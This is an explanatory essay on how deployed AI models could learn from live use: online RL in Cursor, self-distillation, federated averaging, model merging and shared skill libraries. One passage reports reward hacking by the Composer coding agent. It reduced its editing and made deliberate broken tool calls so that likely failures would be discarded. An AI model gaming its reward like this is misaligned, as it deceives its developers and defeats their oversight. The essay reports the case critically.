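The Tab model in Cursor's code editor predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept the suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trained the model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. By September 2025 the model was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

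In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The calculation behind each update is valid only for suggestions from the current weights, so each time the company changes the weights, it has to release the new version and see how users respond. This is called "on-policy" training because the model learns from its own current behaviour. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day. On average, 25 to 33 million requests would arrive in each cycle. Tab probably had all the data it could use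 for each update, and a faster cycle would have helped it more than additional users.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful to programmers but a narrow lesson from such a vast amount of experience.

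Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer and more varied work, such as editing several files and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle for it. The editor records how users respond to the agent's work. Cursor computes rewards from billions of tokens of these interactions and uses the rewards to update all the weights. It then tests whether the new version has got worse at anything, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor says that the signal is noisy even with on-policy data, and that it needs large batches to see progress.

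In A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell 10.3%. Results from real users are better evidence than a benchmark, but the quality gains are small, and the post gives no margins of error. A model could also improve both quality figures by making fewer risky edits, without becoming a better programmer.

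Composer learned to avoid risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it began asking clarifying questions when an edit looked likely to go wrong. Asking is often right, but the reward never made asking a worse choice than editing, and the rate of editing kept falling until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. In another case, Cursor had been discarding sessions in which the agent called a software tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately when it was likely to fail, so that those sessions would not count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

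Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each trick the model tries serves as a bug report. This argument depends on users noticing the trick. A programmer soon sees that an agent has stopped editing code, but firm B's manager was pleased when the bookkeeper skipped the reconciliation.

Live use supplied only part of Composer's training. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the next version's main reinforcement learning took place in simulated sessions. Simulation lets the developer give the agent the same problem several times and compare the attempts, whereas a real user's problem arrives once. Live sessions, however, include the user, the part that developers find hardest to simulate. In November 2026, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok under its models instead of Composer.

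The five-hour cycle also depends on quick feedback. Composer's users usually responded within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before anyone looks at the result, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, since the user would be judging finished work. Feedback on bookkeeping would be slower still. If an auditor found a mistake nine months later, the sessions behind it would have come from a model the company had replaced long before.

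### Patel's objection: one lesson from millions of users

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel argues that systems like Tab are a poor guide to what most jobs require. Tab learned from hundreds of millions of requests a day, but only to predict which edits users accept. Patel says no shipped model has learned different things for different users in this way, because a session that would teach a person a lot contains too little data to improve a model through gradient updates. Most of what makes someone good at a job is specific to the workplace, so there will never be millions of examples of it.

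In the earlier example, firm A imports one file a month from the tax portal. If it takes 100 sessions for the signal in the gradient to equal the noise, firm A alone would need more than eight years. Pooling solves this problem for the portal's missing column, because 10,000 firms supply 10,000 imports a month. It doesn't help with firm A's freight rule, because the other firms' sessions contain no evidence about it.

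Patel adds that developers have used repetition to make up for slow learning. They can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and see which attempts succeed. But nobody can replay a court case or the founding of a business a thousand times, and the outcome may take years to become clear.

A company also can't simply keep every session in context and give them all to every copy, because this would take too much storage. Patel calculates that one older model, Llama 3 70B, stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, so a session of 100,000 tokens takes up about 32 gigabytes. The same model has only 0.075 bits of weights per token of training text, about 35 million times less. Like Hinton's trillion bits, these figures measure storage rather than knowledge.

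The objection is a fair description of products, but it is less certain as a claim about what gradient learning can do, since Fang and colleagues' adapters learned facts about individual users. The number of examples a model needs also depends on how much information each one contains. A training method that could use a manager's message, such as "the tax codes are missing, take them from the invoices", might need far fewer sessions than one that uses only approval or rejection.

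### On-policy self-distillation

Patel's preferred candidate for such a method is on-policy self-distillation. It relies on the fact that a model can often make good use of new information in its context straight away, even though gradient updates take in the same information slowly. As with Fang and colleagues' adapters, the teacher is the model with the information and the student is the model without it. For the bookkeeper, it works like this:

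1. A copy reads its ordinary context x and writes a response y. It imports the portal's file and starts posting entries.
2. Something then reveals what it should have done. Call this c. Here it is the manager's message about the missing tax codes.
3. The training program adds c to the model's context and runs it over the original response. The model writes nothing new. At each token, the program records how probable that token would have been if the model had known c from the start.
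4. The program compares these probabilities with those of the model without c. For token yₜ, the difference is Aₜ = log π(yₜ | x, c, y₍<ₜ₎) − log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), where π is the probability the model gives and y₍<ₜ₎ is the response so far.
5. The program changes the weights so that the model without c moves towards the probabilities it gave with c. From then on, the model works without seeing c.

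Suppose that, when the copy decides what to do with the file, the student gives the word "post" a probability of 60% and "check" 10%. After reading the manager's message, the teacher gives them 5% and 70%. The difference in log probability for "post" is ln(0.05/0.60) ≈ −2.5, so training makes it less likely. For "check", the difference is ln(0.70/0.10) ≈ +1.9. The simplest version of the program adjusts only words that the copy wrote, so it would directly lower the probability of "post". A fuller version compares the probabilities of every possible next word and would also raise the probability of "check". Where the message has no bearing on the next word, the student's and teacher's probabilities hardly differ, so training barely changes the student's.

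*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers can keep the teacher's original weights throughout training, replace them from time to time with the student's new weights, or use a slowly moving average of the student's weights.

The method answers part of Patel's objection. The teacher's probabilities show where the new information would have changed what the copy did, which a single reward at the end of a job can't do. The method also needs no grade. But it is limited to what the message contains and what the model can infer from it, and the teacher has to understand the message.

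It fits easily into central training. Each copy's session supplies its own c, and the company computes a gradient from each session and averages the gradients as before. But the student doesn't see c, so if nothing in x identifies firm A, training on firm A's freight rule will change how the model treats freight for every firm. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) describes one way to avoid this. The system keeps a running set of hypotheses about what a user prefers and shows them to both teacher and student. Only the teacher sees the user's next message. The student can then learn how to act on a known preference without storing every user's preferences in its weights.

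The best controlled results come from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They taught a model with 7 billion weights about natural disasters that happened after its original training, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. The self-distilled model got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% after ordinary training on questions and answers and 9% after training on the articles alone. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed international aid, self-distillation scored 98% and question-and-answer training 80%. In a separate test with three skills taught in turn, the self-distilled model kept the earlier skills, while the model given ordinary training lost much of them.

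Gradient learning is still less efficient than a human reader in these results. The researchers generated questions and answers totaling about five times the length of the articles, and self-distillation took about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary training. The same model got 91% of the answers fully right without any training when it had the right article in its context. The method also depends on a capable teacher. On science questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary training, while models with 7 and 14 billion did better by four and seven points, respectively. As a side effect, the student sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had no text.

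Shenfeld and colleagues used worked examples and reference material, which are rarely available in real sessions. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) came closer to learning from a fleet. It used 14,000 conversations between people and chatbots, about 50,000 exchanges, and took each user's next message as c. In one example, a user asks for only YES or NO, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. Given the complaint, the teacher assigns the explanation a low probability, and training discourages it. When the user's next message was about something else, the probabilities barely moved, so the message had little effect on training.

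Training Qwen3-8B on these conversations raised its score on a general helpfulness test from 49.3 to 51.9 and on an instruction-following test from 83.9 to 85.0. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on helpfulness but lost 1.2 on hard math and coding problems. Training the smaller model to imitate the logged replies halved its helpfulness score, since many of those replies came from older models and had displeased users. The conversations had also been filtered, and the resulting set was rich in complaints and requests for changes. Training Qwen3-8B on a random selection instead raised its helpfulness score by only 1.4 points and slightly lowered its score on hard problems. Pooling many users' ordinary conversations can therefore improve a model, but the gains from 50,000 exchanges were modest.

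The method seems to need much less data to learn one person's taste. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's answers beat the original's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. When the user's preference reversed, the model's answers soon changed to match. This is the strongest evidence against Patel's view that one user supplies too little data. But a preference for short answers affects every reply, so every exchange provides evidence about it, whereas Firm A's freight rule may come up only twice a month. The simulated user was also another language model, which judged the answers and may have been more consistent than a person would be.

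Cursor used self-distillation alongside ordinary rewards to train Composer 2.5, a large commercial model, though it does not say that it used live sessions for this. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a long task in which the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on. One mistake among hundreds of calls hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short reminder of the available tools just before the mistake, uses the model with the reminder as the teacher, and trains only on that turn. The announcement gives no separate figure for how much this helped.

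Someone still has to choose what extra context the teacher gets. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) points out that changing this context can alter both the size and the direction of the update, and that a teacher whose predictions differ more from the student's isn't necessarily more helpful. If firm A's manager writes only "wrong again", the teacher may assign lower probability to the whole response without identifying the missing column. Users can also push the model in a bad direction, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method doesn't distinguish honest feedback from attempts at manipulation.

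Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI could work with someone for a week and receive a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the company would distil what the AI had learned into the base model, and every user would benefit. The experiments so far fall well short of that, because most involve short exchanges or single questions. In a week's work, an early mistake affects everything after it. If the bookkeeper enters the wrong opening balance on Monday, the teacher can identify the error, but the rest of the week's record is work that a copy with the right balance would not have done. Patel mentions that the teacher could rewrite the work from the mistake onward, so that the student learns from the corrected version. For a bookkeeper, the teacher would have to predict how the bank, the suppliers and the manager would have responded to entries that nobody made.

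## Averaging copies that have learned separately

Central training requires collecting every copy's sessions in one place, which a company can't always do. Some customers, for example, won't let confidential work leave their own machines. Each copy can instead train where it works and send the company only the change in its weights. The company averages the changes and sends the result to the whole fleet. But the copies' weights diverge as they train separately, and averaging several good models can produce a bad one.

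### Federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the standard method, federated averaging, in 2016. They had phones in mind, which hold useful data such as typed messages but have slow and unreliable connections. For the AI bookkeeper, one round would go like this:

1. The company sends the current weights W to a selection of firms.
2. At each firm, a training program makes a number of gradient updates using that firm's own sessions.
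3. Firm i sends back Δᵢ, the difference between its new weights and W. The sessions stay where they are.
4. The company averages the changes, giving more weight to firms with more sessions. If firm i has nᵢ sessions and the selected firms have n in total, the new weights are W + Σᵢ (nᵢ/n)Δᵢ.
5. The next round starts from the new weights.

If every firm made just one update per round, using all its sessions, the result would be the same as averaging gradients centrally. Making many updates per round lets the firms communicate less often. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a method that synchronised after every update.

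After the first local update, however, the copies no longer have the same weights, so each copy computes its later gradients on a slightly different model. This does little harm if the firms' sessions are alike, but if they differ, each copy moves towards the weights that suit its own firm, which researchers call client drift.

### Why the average of two optima is not the joint optimum

A model with a single weight, w, shows the problem. Suppose copy 1's error on its firm's sessions is 9(w − 1)² and copy 2's error on its firm's sessions is (w + 1)². Trained separately, copy 1 settles at w = 1 and copy 2 at w = −1. Training one model on both firms' sessions minimises the sum of the two errors. The slope of the sum is 18(w − 1) + 2(w + 1) = 20w − 16, which is zero at w = 0.8, where the total error is 3.6.

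If the company averages the two copies only after both finish training, it gets w = 0, where the total error is 10. The joint optimum is close to 1 because copy 1's error rises nine times as steeply as copy 2's, and averaging the finished weights doesn't take that difference into account.

Short rounds preserve that information, because a steeper error produces a larger gradient. With a learning rate of 0.01, each update takes copy 1 18% of the remaining distance to 1, but takes copy 2 only 2% of the remaining distance to −1. If the copies make K updates between averages, the averaged weight eventually settles at

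w = (b − a)/(2 − a − b), where a = 0.82ᴷ and b = 0.98ᴷ.

| Updates between averages | Where the weight settles | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 3.60 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 3.64 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 3.82 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 6.93 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 8.91 |
| Until both copies finish | 0 | 10.00 |

With up to ten updates per round, the copies come close to the joint optimum and communicate far less often. With 50, copy 1 reaches its own optimum early in each round and stays there, while copy 2 keeps moving the other way. Running more rounds of 50 updates doesn't help, because the process settles at 0.22.

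SCAFFOLD, a method that Karimireddy and colleagues published in 2020, corrects for this drift. Each copy keeps an estimate cᵢ of its own typical gradient, and the company keeps the average, c. During local training, the copy replaces its gradient g with g − cᵢ + c, which removes the part of the gradient specific to its own firm. At w = 0.8, copy 1's gradient is −3.6 and copy 2's is +3.6, so c = 0. Copy 1's corrected gradient is −3.6 + 3.6 + 0 = 0, and copy 2's is also zero, so both copies stay at the joint optimum no matter how many local updates they make. In a real network, the estimates go out of date as the weights change. SCAFFOLD also roughly doubles the data that each copy sends, and it works best when the same copies take part repeatedly, since a new copy has no estimate of its own gradient.

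### Merging finished models

Model merging takes the opposite approach to short rounds. Each specialist trains until it is good at its own task, and the developer combines them once, by arithmetic on their weights. The simplest method averages the weights. Another, task arithmetic, treats what each specialist learned as a vector. If θ₀ is the common starting model and θᵢ is specialist i, its task vector is τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, and the merged model is

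θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ),

where the developer chooses λ by testing a few values. Setting λ to 1/n gives the simple average.

The choice of λ matters because different specialists often change different weights. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, specialist A's training raises it to 0.56, and specialists B and C leave it alone. The simple average is 0.52, so two-thirds of A's change is lost. Setting λ to 1 keeps all of it, but also adds together every change the specialists have in common, so the merged model can overshoot badly. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports such a case for a small model that makes decisions rather than writing text. Adding four specialists' full vectors kept 42% of their gains on average and lowered the model's general accuracy by 9 points.

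In the one-weight example, the developer could fix the average by weighting each finished model by the steepness of its error: (9 × 1 + 1 × (−1))/10 = 0.8. A method called Fisher merging estimates a weighting like this for every weight in a network. But He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared eight merging methods on language models in *MergeBench*, and Fisher merging did relatively badly in most tests. They suspect that its estimates, which treat each weight separately, miss too much of how the weights work together.

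**Merging depends on a common starting point.** A network's internal units have no fixed order. One network might use its first unit to detect dates and its second to detect amounts, while another does the reverse. Both work equally well, but averaging them produces two units that each respond half to dates and half to amounts. McMahan and colleagues showed this in 2016 with pairs of networks that recognised handwritten digits, each trained on its own set of 600 examples. The average was much worse than either network when the two had started from different random weights, but better than both when they had started from the same weights.

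Developers can sometimes repair a mismatch afterwards. *Model Merging* (2026) describes MergeMany, which repeatedly reorders each network's units to match the average of the others before averaging them all. Copies of a deployed model don't need this, because they begin with identical weights. Adapters need a little more care, because an adapter changes a weight matrix by the product UV. If one adapter has U = 1 and V = 1 and another has U = −1 and V = −1, they make the same change, but averaging U and V separately gives 0 × 0 = 0, so the developer should average the products instead.

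A shared starting point helps less as the specialists move away from it. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compared language specialists after 256 and 2,048 training steps. The longer training raised the specialists' own accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9% but lowered the merged models' accuracy by at least 2.4 points with every merging method. The best stopping point also depends on the method. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that some methods that discard part of each specialist's change before merging worked best with specialists trained well past their individual optimum, especially in larger models. Simple averaging always worked best with specialists that had stopped early, so a company that plans to average its copies should do it before they have finished learning.

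### How much of each specialist survives

The usual measure of a merge is the merged model's score on each specialist's task, divided by that specialist's own score. Yadav, Vu and colleagues used this measure in the first large study of merging, *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024). They trained specialists in eight kinds of task, such as summarisation and sentiment analysis, from versions of Google's PaLM-2 with 1 to 64 billion weights, and merged two, four, six or eight at a time. Larger models lost less of their performance when merged, as did models that had learned to follow instructions before the specialist training.

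He and colleagues tested harder skills and newer models. They trained five specialists, in mathematics, coding, instruction following, multilingual understanding and safety, from each of eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They found the same two patterns, and suggest that instruction training helps because it lengthens the path the specialists share. Cohere merged specialists at a much larger scale to build a commercial model with 111 billion weights. *Command A* (2025), the model's technical report, says that merging reduced performance by only 1.8% on average and preserved coding least well.

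Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) report much less encouraging results in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*. For each of several models, they trained one specialist on each of eight standard language tasks, then merged the eight specialists. The table gives their results for simple averaging with three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Study | Models merged | Weights in each model | Share of specialists' scores kept |
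|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues, without instruction training | 2, then 8 | 8 billion | 66%, then 39% |
| Yadav and colleagues, with instruction training | 2, then 8 | 8 billion | 91%, then 86% |
| He and colleagues, best methods, without instruction training | 5 | 2–3 billion | about 80% |
| He and colleagues, without instruction training | 5 | 8–9 billion | over 90% |
| *Command A* | several | 111 billion | about 98% |
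| Cao and colleagues | 8 | 3, 7 and 14 billion | 86%, 83% and 81% |

In Cao and colleagues' results, the larger Qwen models did slightly worse than the smaller ones, and some scores fell much further than the averages show. On one task with only two possible answers, the specialist with 14 billion weights was right 84.5% of the time and the merged model 12.7%, far worse than guessing. They also merged 25 random groups of eight adapters, all trained from one model with 7 billion weights. In two-thirds of the groups, the score on at least one task fell by more than 30%, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original performance.

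Cao and colleagues found that the choice of tasks to merge mattered far more than the merging method. Performance on a task tended to collapse when its specialist represented the same inputs very differently from the other specialists. When they replaced one such specialist in a group with a more compatible one, the worst loss in the group fell from 71% to between 18% and 19%. The high scores for large models are therefore probably due partly to the choice of skills. Cohere selected its specialists to go together, but the copies of a deployed bookkeeper would learn from whichever firms bought it.

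**More models bring diminishing returns.** Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, evaluated 10,866 merged models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and up to nine specialists in areas of mathematics, science and coding. They measured the average error in predicting text from all nine areas. For a model with N weights and k specialists, the expected error closely followed

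L(N, k) = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b),

where L∞ is a floor that falls as the model grows, A sets how much the extra specialists help, and b is a small constant. Six specialists were enough for 90% of the total improvement.

This result looks better than the others mainly because it measures something different. When Wang and colleagues merged three specialists, they also tested the merged model on six areas that none of the three had studied, so adding a fourth specialist nearly always helped the total. The average could improve even while the merged model lost some of each original specialist's skill. Their theory also explains the floor. As k grows, the merged model approaches the starting model plus the average change across all specialists, so anything specific to one specialist shrinks towards nothing. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) merged two to ten adapters and reports that adding more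 past a certain number could make the result worse.

An alternative to merging is joint training on everyone's data. In experiments by He and colleagues, joint training generally did better than merging on the specialists' own tasks, particularly when the tasks didn't conflict, but the merged models kept more of the starting model's general knowledge. Yadav and colleagues found that merges of more than six large, instruction-trained specialists also did better than jointly trained models on kinds of task that neither had trained on.

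### Merging after reinforcement learning

Most of these specialists learned from worked examples, but copies that learn on the job will often learn from rewards. A practical reason to merge in that case is that joint reinforcement learning needs a working environment for every task at once, whereas separate teams can each train a specialist in their own environment.

In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged three agents that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning from the same 7-billion-weight model. One wrote code, one used software tools and one answered questions about long documents. Training had changed 3.2% of the weights in the coding agent, 46.2% in the tool agent and 54.3% in the long-document agent. Many changes occurred in only one agent, so averaging the three cut those changes to a third of their size,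 as in the example with 0.50 and 0.56. Yuan and colleagues' method, RAM, averages changes only where at least two agents changed the same weight and keeps all other changes in full. A variant, RAM+, enlarges the unshared changes by up to 20%.

| Model | Average score on 12 tests |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.7 |
| Each test given to its own specialist | 64.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 58.3 |
| RAM | 64.8 |
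| RAM+ | 66.6 |

Models merged with RAM and RAM+ matched or slightly beat a system that sends every question to the right specialist. Some of the apparent improvement is fragile because it rests on few questions. The spacing between scores suggests that the largest gain over a specialist, from 58.3% to 70.8% on a test of tool use, came from three more correct answers out of 24.

The table also shows that the usual measure, the share of the specialists' score that a merged model keeps, makes merging look better than it is. Task arithmetic kept 90% of the specialists' average score of 64.4, but the starting model already scored 48.7. It kept only 61% of what the specialists had *gained* from training ((58.3 − 48.7)/(64.4 − 48.7)). For tool use alone, it kept 84% of the score and 35% of the gain. The gain is what matters for a fleet that pools experience, because every copy already has the starting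 model's abilities.

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) compares merged models with a jointly trained one, which Yuan and colleagues did not have. It used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out everyday digital tasks in simulated apps. One specialist with 8 billion weights trained on the easiest tasks, another on harder ones, and a third model on both. Of 168 new tasks, the starting model completed 11, two merges of the specialists completed 24 and 26, and the jointly trained model completed 27. The last three results are too close to tell apart.

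On a finer score, the share of checks passed on each task, joint training got 0.54 and the merges about 0.45. McClendon warns against reading much into this, since one of the specialists also beat the merges on the finer score but not on completed tasks, and each model came from a single training run. The merged models' scores were closer to the average of the two specialists than to the better of them on each task, as one would expect if averaging weights partly averages competence too. The experiment gives some support to merging after reinforcement learning, but only for two specialists in closely related work.

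### Repeated cycles of diverging and merging

The 2026 Pathways AI essay on agent swarms proposes combining continual learning with merging. Each user would have an agent whose weights keep changing as it learns, perhaps every night from the day's work. The AI company would repeatedly merge these agents into an improved common model, from which they would diverge again. A large firm could do the same with its departments' agents, and a "CEO agent" could then draw on what all of them had learned. The essay supports the proposal by saying that merging often recovers a large fraction of the combined models' performance, but it also says that continual learning still has unsolved problems, including catastrophic forgetting.

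The claim about merging is fair for a few large models with compatible skills when judged by scores. It is weaker when judged by gains, and it often fails for random groups of eight. Merging repeatedly should work better than merging once, as most of these experiments did, because the copies return to a common point before they have moved far from it, as in the one-weight example.

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to such a cycle in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*. They first merged a pure coding specialist with a pure mathematics specialist, and the mathematics score fell from about 85% to below 50% as they increased the coding specialist's share. When each specialist had trained on 70% of its own material and 30% of the other's, the merged model stayed strong at both subjects over a wide range of shares.

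The full method trains several branches, merges them, and trains new branches from the merged model. Tests of each round's merges determine how much of the other branches' material each branch gets in the next round. With three branches and models of 4 and 7 billion weights, this method scored higher on average than any of the one-off merges, with 25 to 30% less training. *Pangu Embedded* (2025) describes a similar cycle for training a reasoning model. After each round, the developer averages the changes in several saved versions, scales the result, and adds it to the last merged model.

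Neither cycle closely resembles a fleet of users' agents. Kim and colleagues could give every branch some of the others' data, but firms that keep their sessions in-house won't allow that. The company could instead give every firm the same general bookkeeping examples to train on alongside its own sessions. That might also keep the copies from diverging, although Kim and colleagues didn't test it.

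The number of copies is a bigger problem. Suppose 10,000 firms take part, the company weights them equally, and only firm A's copy has learned a certain lesson. The first merge puts one ten-thousandth of the necessary change into the common model. If firm A's copy relearns the rest before each nightly merge, and no other copy pushes the other way, the common model has half the lesson after about 6,900 nights, or 19 years. Until then, firm A's copy starts each morning with most of the lesson gone, unless the company lets it keep some private weights. If 1,000 of the firms' copies have learned the same lesson, the common model has half of it within seven nights.

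Averaging thus favours lessons that many copies have learned. This suits the bookkeeper in some ways, because knowledge of the fault in the tax portal would spread quickly and firm A's freight rule would not. But it works badly for a kind of fraud that only a few copies have seen, which is where pooling should help most. A developer who trains centrally can find those few sessions and emphasise them in training, but one who receives only weight changes can't easily tell a valuable rare lesson from a local habit or a mistake.

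**Communication is unlikely to be the main obstacle.** In 2023 Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted federated averaging to language-model training in a method called DiLoCo. Eight groups of machines each made 500 updates between exchanges. The program then treated the average change as a gradient and applied it with momentum, which carries over part of the previous round's movement. The resulting model was as good as one trained by synchronising after every update, with 500 times less communication. In 2025 they improved the method by sending the weights in parts while training continued and by recording the changes less precisely, which cut the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold at similar quality. However, their machines trained on ordinary text, which gives far more feedback than a manager's approval at the end of a session.

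Copies that merge nightly need to exchange updates only once a day. For a model with 8 billion weights, an update to every weight takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so 10,000 copies would send 160 terabytes. If they trained adapters with 40 million weights instead, each copy would send 80 megabytes and all 10,000 would send 800 gigabytes, which is easy to transfer overnight.

Even so, sending the sessions would take less bandwidth. A hundred transcripts like the 850,000-bit one from firm A take about 11 megabytes, roughly an eighth of the size of the adapter. DiLoCo saves communication only when compared with exchanging weights after every update. The main reason to average weights across a deployed fleet is therefore that the sessions can't leave the places where the copies work. If the sessions can be moved, the company will usually get more out of them by training one model on all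 of them.

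## Sharing lessons as text: common memories and skill libraries

A company that can collect its copies' sessions can also pool the lessons from them without any training. A program reads the sessions, writes the lessons down as instructions, and stores them where every copy can open them. Developers call a set of these instructions a skill. A skill is usually a folder containing a text file with a name, a short description and a procedure, sometimes with scripts the copy can run. At the start of a session, a copy sees only the names and descriptions, and it loads the full text of a skill when the description seems to fit the task. Since the weights don't change, a lesson from Monday's sessions can reach every copy on Tuesday.

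### SkillClaw's nightly cycle

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, describe a system of this kind for users of the personal agent OpenClaw. Applied to the AI bookkeeper, it would work like this:

1. During the day, the system records every session in full, including each action and each tool's reply. The final answer alone isn't enough, because it rarely reveals a badly formatted command or a skipped check.
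2. The system groups the sessions by the skill they used, such as "import a tax file". Sessions that used no skill form a separate group.
3. A model called the evolver compares the successes and failures in each group. If imports fail whenever the file comes from the tax portal, the skill probably lacks something about the portal.
4. The evolver refines the skill, creates a new one, or changes nothing. Its instructions tell it to keep whatever the successful sessions relied on, and not to rewrite correct advice just because a copy ignored it. In the group without a skill, it looks for procedures that keep recurring.
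5. At night, idle users' machines run the old and new versions on tasks from that day, and a model compares the results. The new version replaces the old one only if it does better.
6. By the next morning, every user's copy has the accepted version.

Comparing sessions from different firms helps the evolver tell a general fault in a skill from a problem specific to one firm, which it couldn't do with sessions from a single firm. But the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since firms where a skill works may differ in many ways from firms where it fails.

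### Six days with eight users

Ma and colleagues simulated eight users for six days on a benchmark of practical computer tasks. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max ran the agents and also wrote and judged the skills. The table gives the success rates for the four categories they reported. It also shows how many nights the system proposed new text, and on how many of those nights it accepted any.

| Category | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 4 | Day 6 | Nights accepted |
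|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 60.34% | 60.34% | 1 of 3 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 30.00% | 34.55% | 34.55% | 1 of 5 |
| Creative work | 11.57% | 21.80% | 21.80% | 21.80% | 1 of 6 |
| Safety | 24.00% | 24.00% | 24.00% | 32.00% | 3 of 5 |

Most of the improvement came after the first night, from simple changes. The search skill gained an instruction to check that a file exists before reading it, and the creative skill gained one to check the agent's working folder. For social tasks, the evolver turned a loose description of how to summarise office messages into a strict sequence of steps. The system then rejected all of the more ambitious proposals in these three categories, including a method for planning searches and a general procedure for turning documents, images and videos into posters, web pages and slides.

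The later gains are doubtful. Search rose from 30.00% to 34.55%, and safety from 24% to 32%, after nights on which no skill had changed. The system had retested the same skills and kept the higher score. New text can therefore account for at most 7.3 of the 11.8 points gained in search and none of the 8 points gained in safety. A score that can only rise will drift upwards by chance. If an agent's true success rate is 30% and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points, the best of six measurements will average about 36%.

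A smaller test suggests that this kind of text helps more when a task depends on specific details than when it takes judgement. After one round of changes, success at saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because the skill now supplied details such as the right folder and format. Success at working out deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%.

SkillClaw also has no comparison with a user whose agent learned alone, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from pooling eight users' sessions and how much came from writing lessons down at all.

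### Pooled skills against skills learned alone

*FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in a simulation of ten clients that keep their sessions private and share one skill document. In each round, three clients work through their own tasks and propose edits to particular rules in the document. A server merges the edits, and all ten clients test the result on their own examples. The new version goes into use only if its overall score is at least as high as the old one's.

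Lan and colleagues tried this with three models on three kinds of question: searching for facts, research-level mathematics, and reading documents. Averaging their nine results for each method gives the following.

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No skill document | 59.7% |
| Each client learns alone | 63.6% |
| Ten finished documents merged once | 64.4% |
| Edits merged over several rounds | 67.8% |
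| One learner with access to the pooled data | 68.9% |

Pooling over several rounds beat learning alone in all nine cases, by 1.6 to 10.1 points. Merging ten finished documents once added less than a point on average. Merging weights is similar, in that copies usually combine better if they merge frequently than if they have already diverged. The lessons also carried over to test questions the system hadn't seen. But each document covered only one kind of question, and every client could test it on examples with known answers, which a firm using the bookkeeper mostly wouldn't have.

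In *FederatedSkill*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a larger gain on office tasks that grew steadily harder. Three agents running the same model solved 37.4% of the tasks when each learned alone and 45.8% when they shared edits to their skills. In another test, three agents running different models solved 56 of 123 tasks of five types when learning alone, 61 with one common set of skills, and 74 when the server rewrote the shared lessons to suit each model. Copies in a fleet all run the same model, so they need this rewriting less, although they may still need different skills for different firms.

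### Finding the right skill

A shared library is useful only if copies open the right document, and this gets harder as the library grows. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 84 tasks for which people had written tailored skills. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 35.4% of the tasks with no skills and 55.4% when told to load all the tailored ones. When it could choose which to load, it solved 51.2%, and mixing in irrelevant skills cut this to 43.5%. When it had to search a collection of 34,000 skills, it solved 40.1%. With the tailored skills removed from that collection, it solved 38.4%, so the gain over having no skills fell from 20 percentage points to 3.

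Two weaker models did slightly worse with the general collection than with no skills, perhaps because they spent effort following unhelpful instructions. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) adds that a skill can fail when an agent follows it too rigidly. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that sharing between users helped, but larger pools did not necessarily help more.

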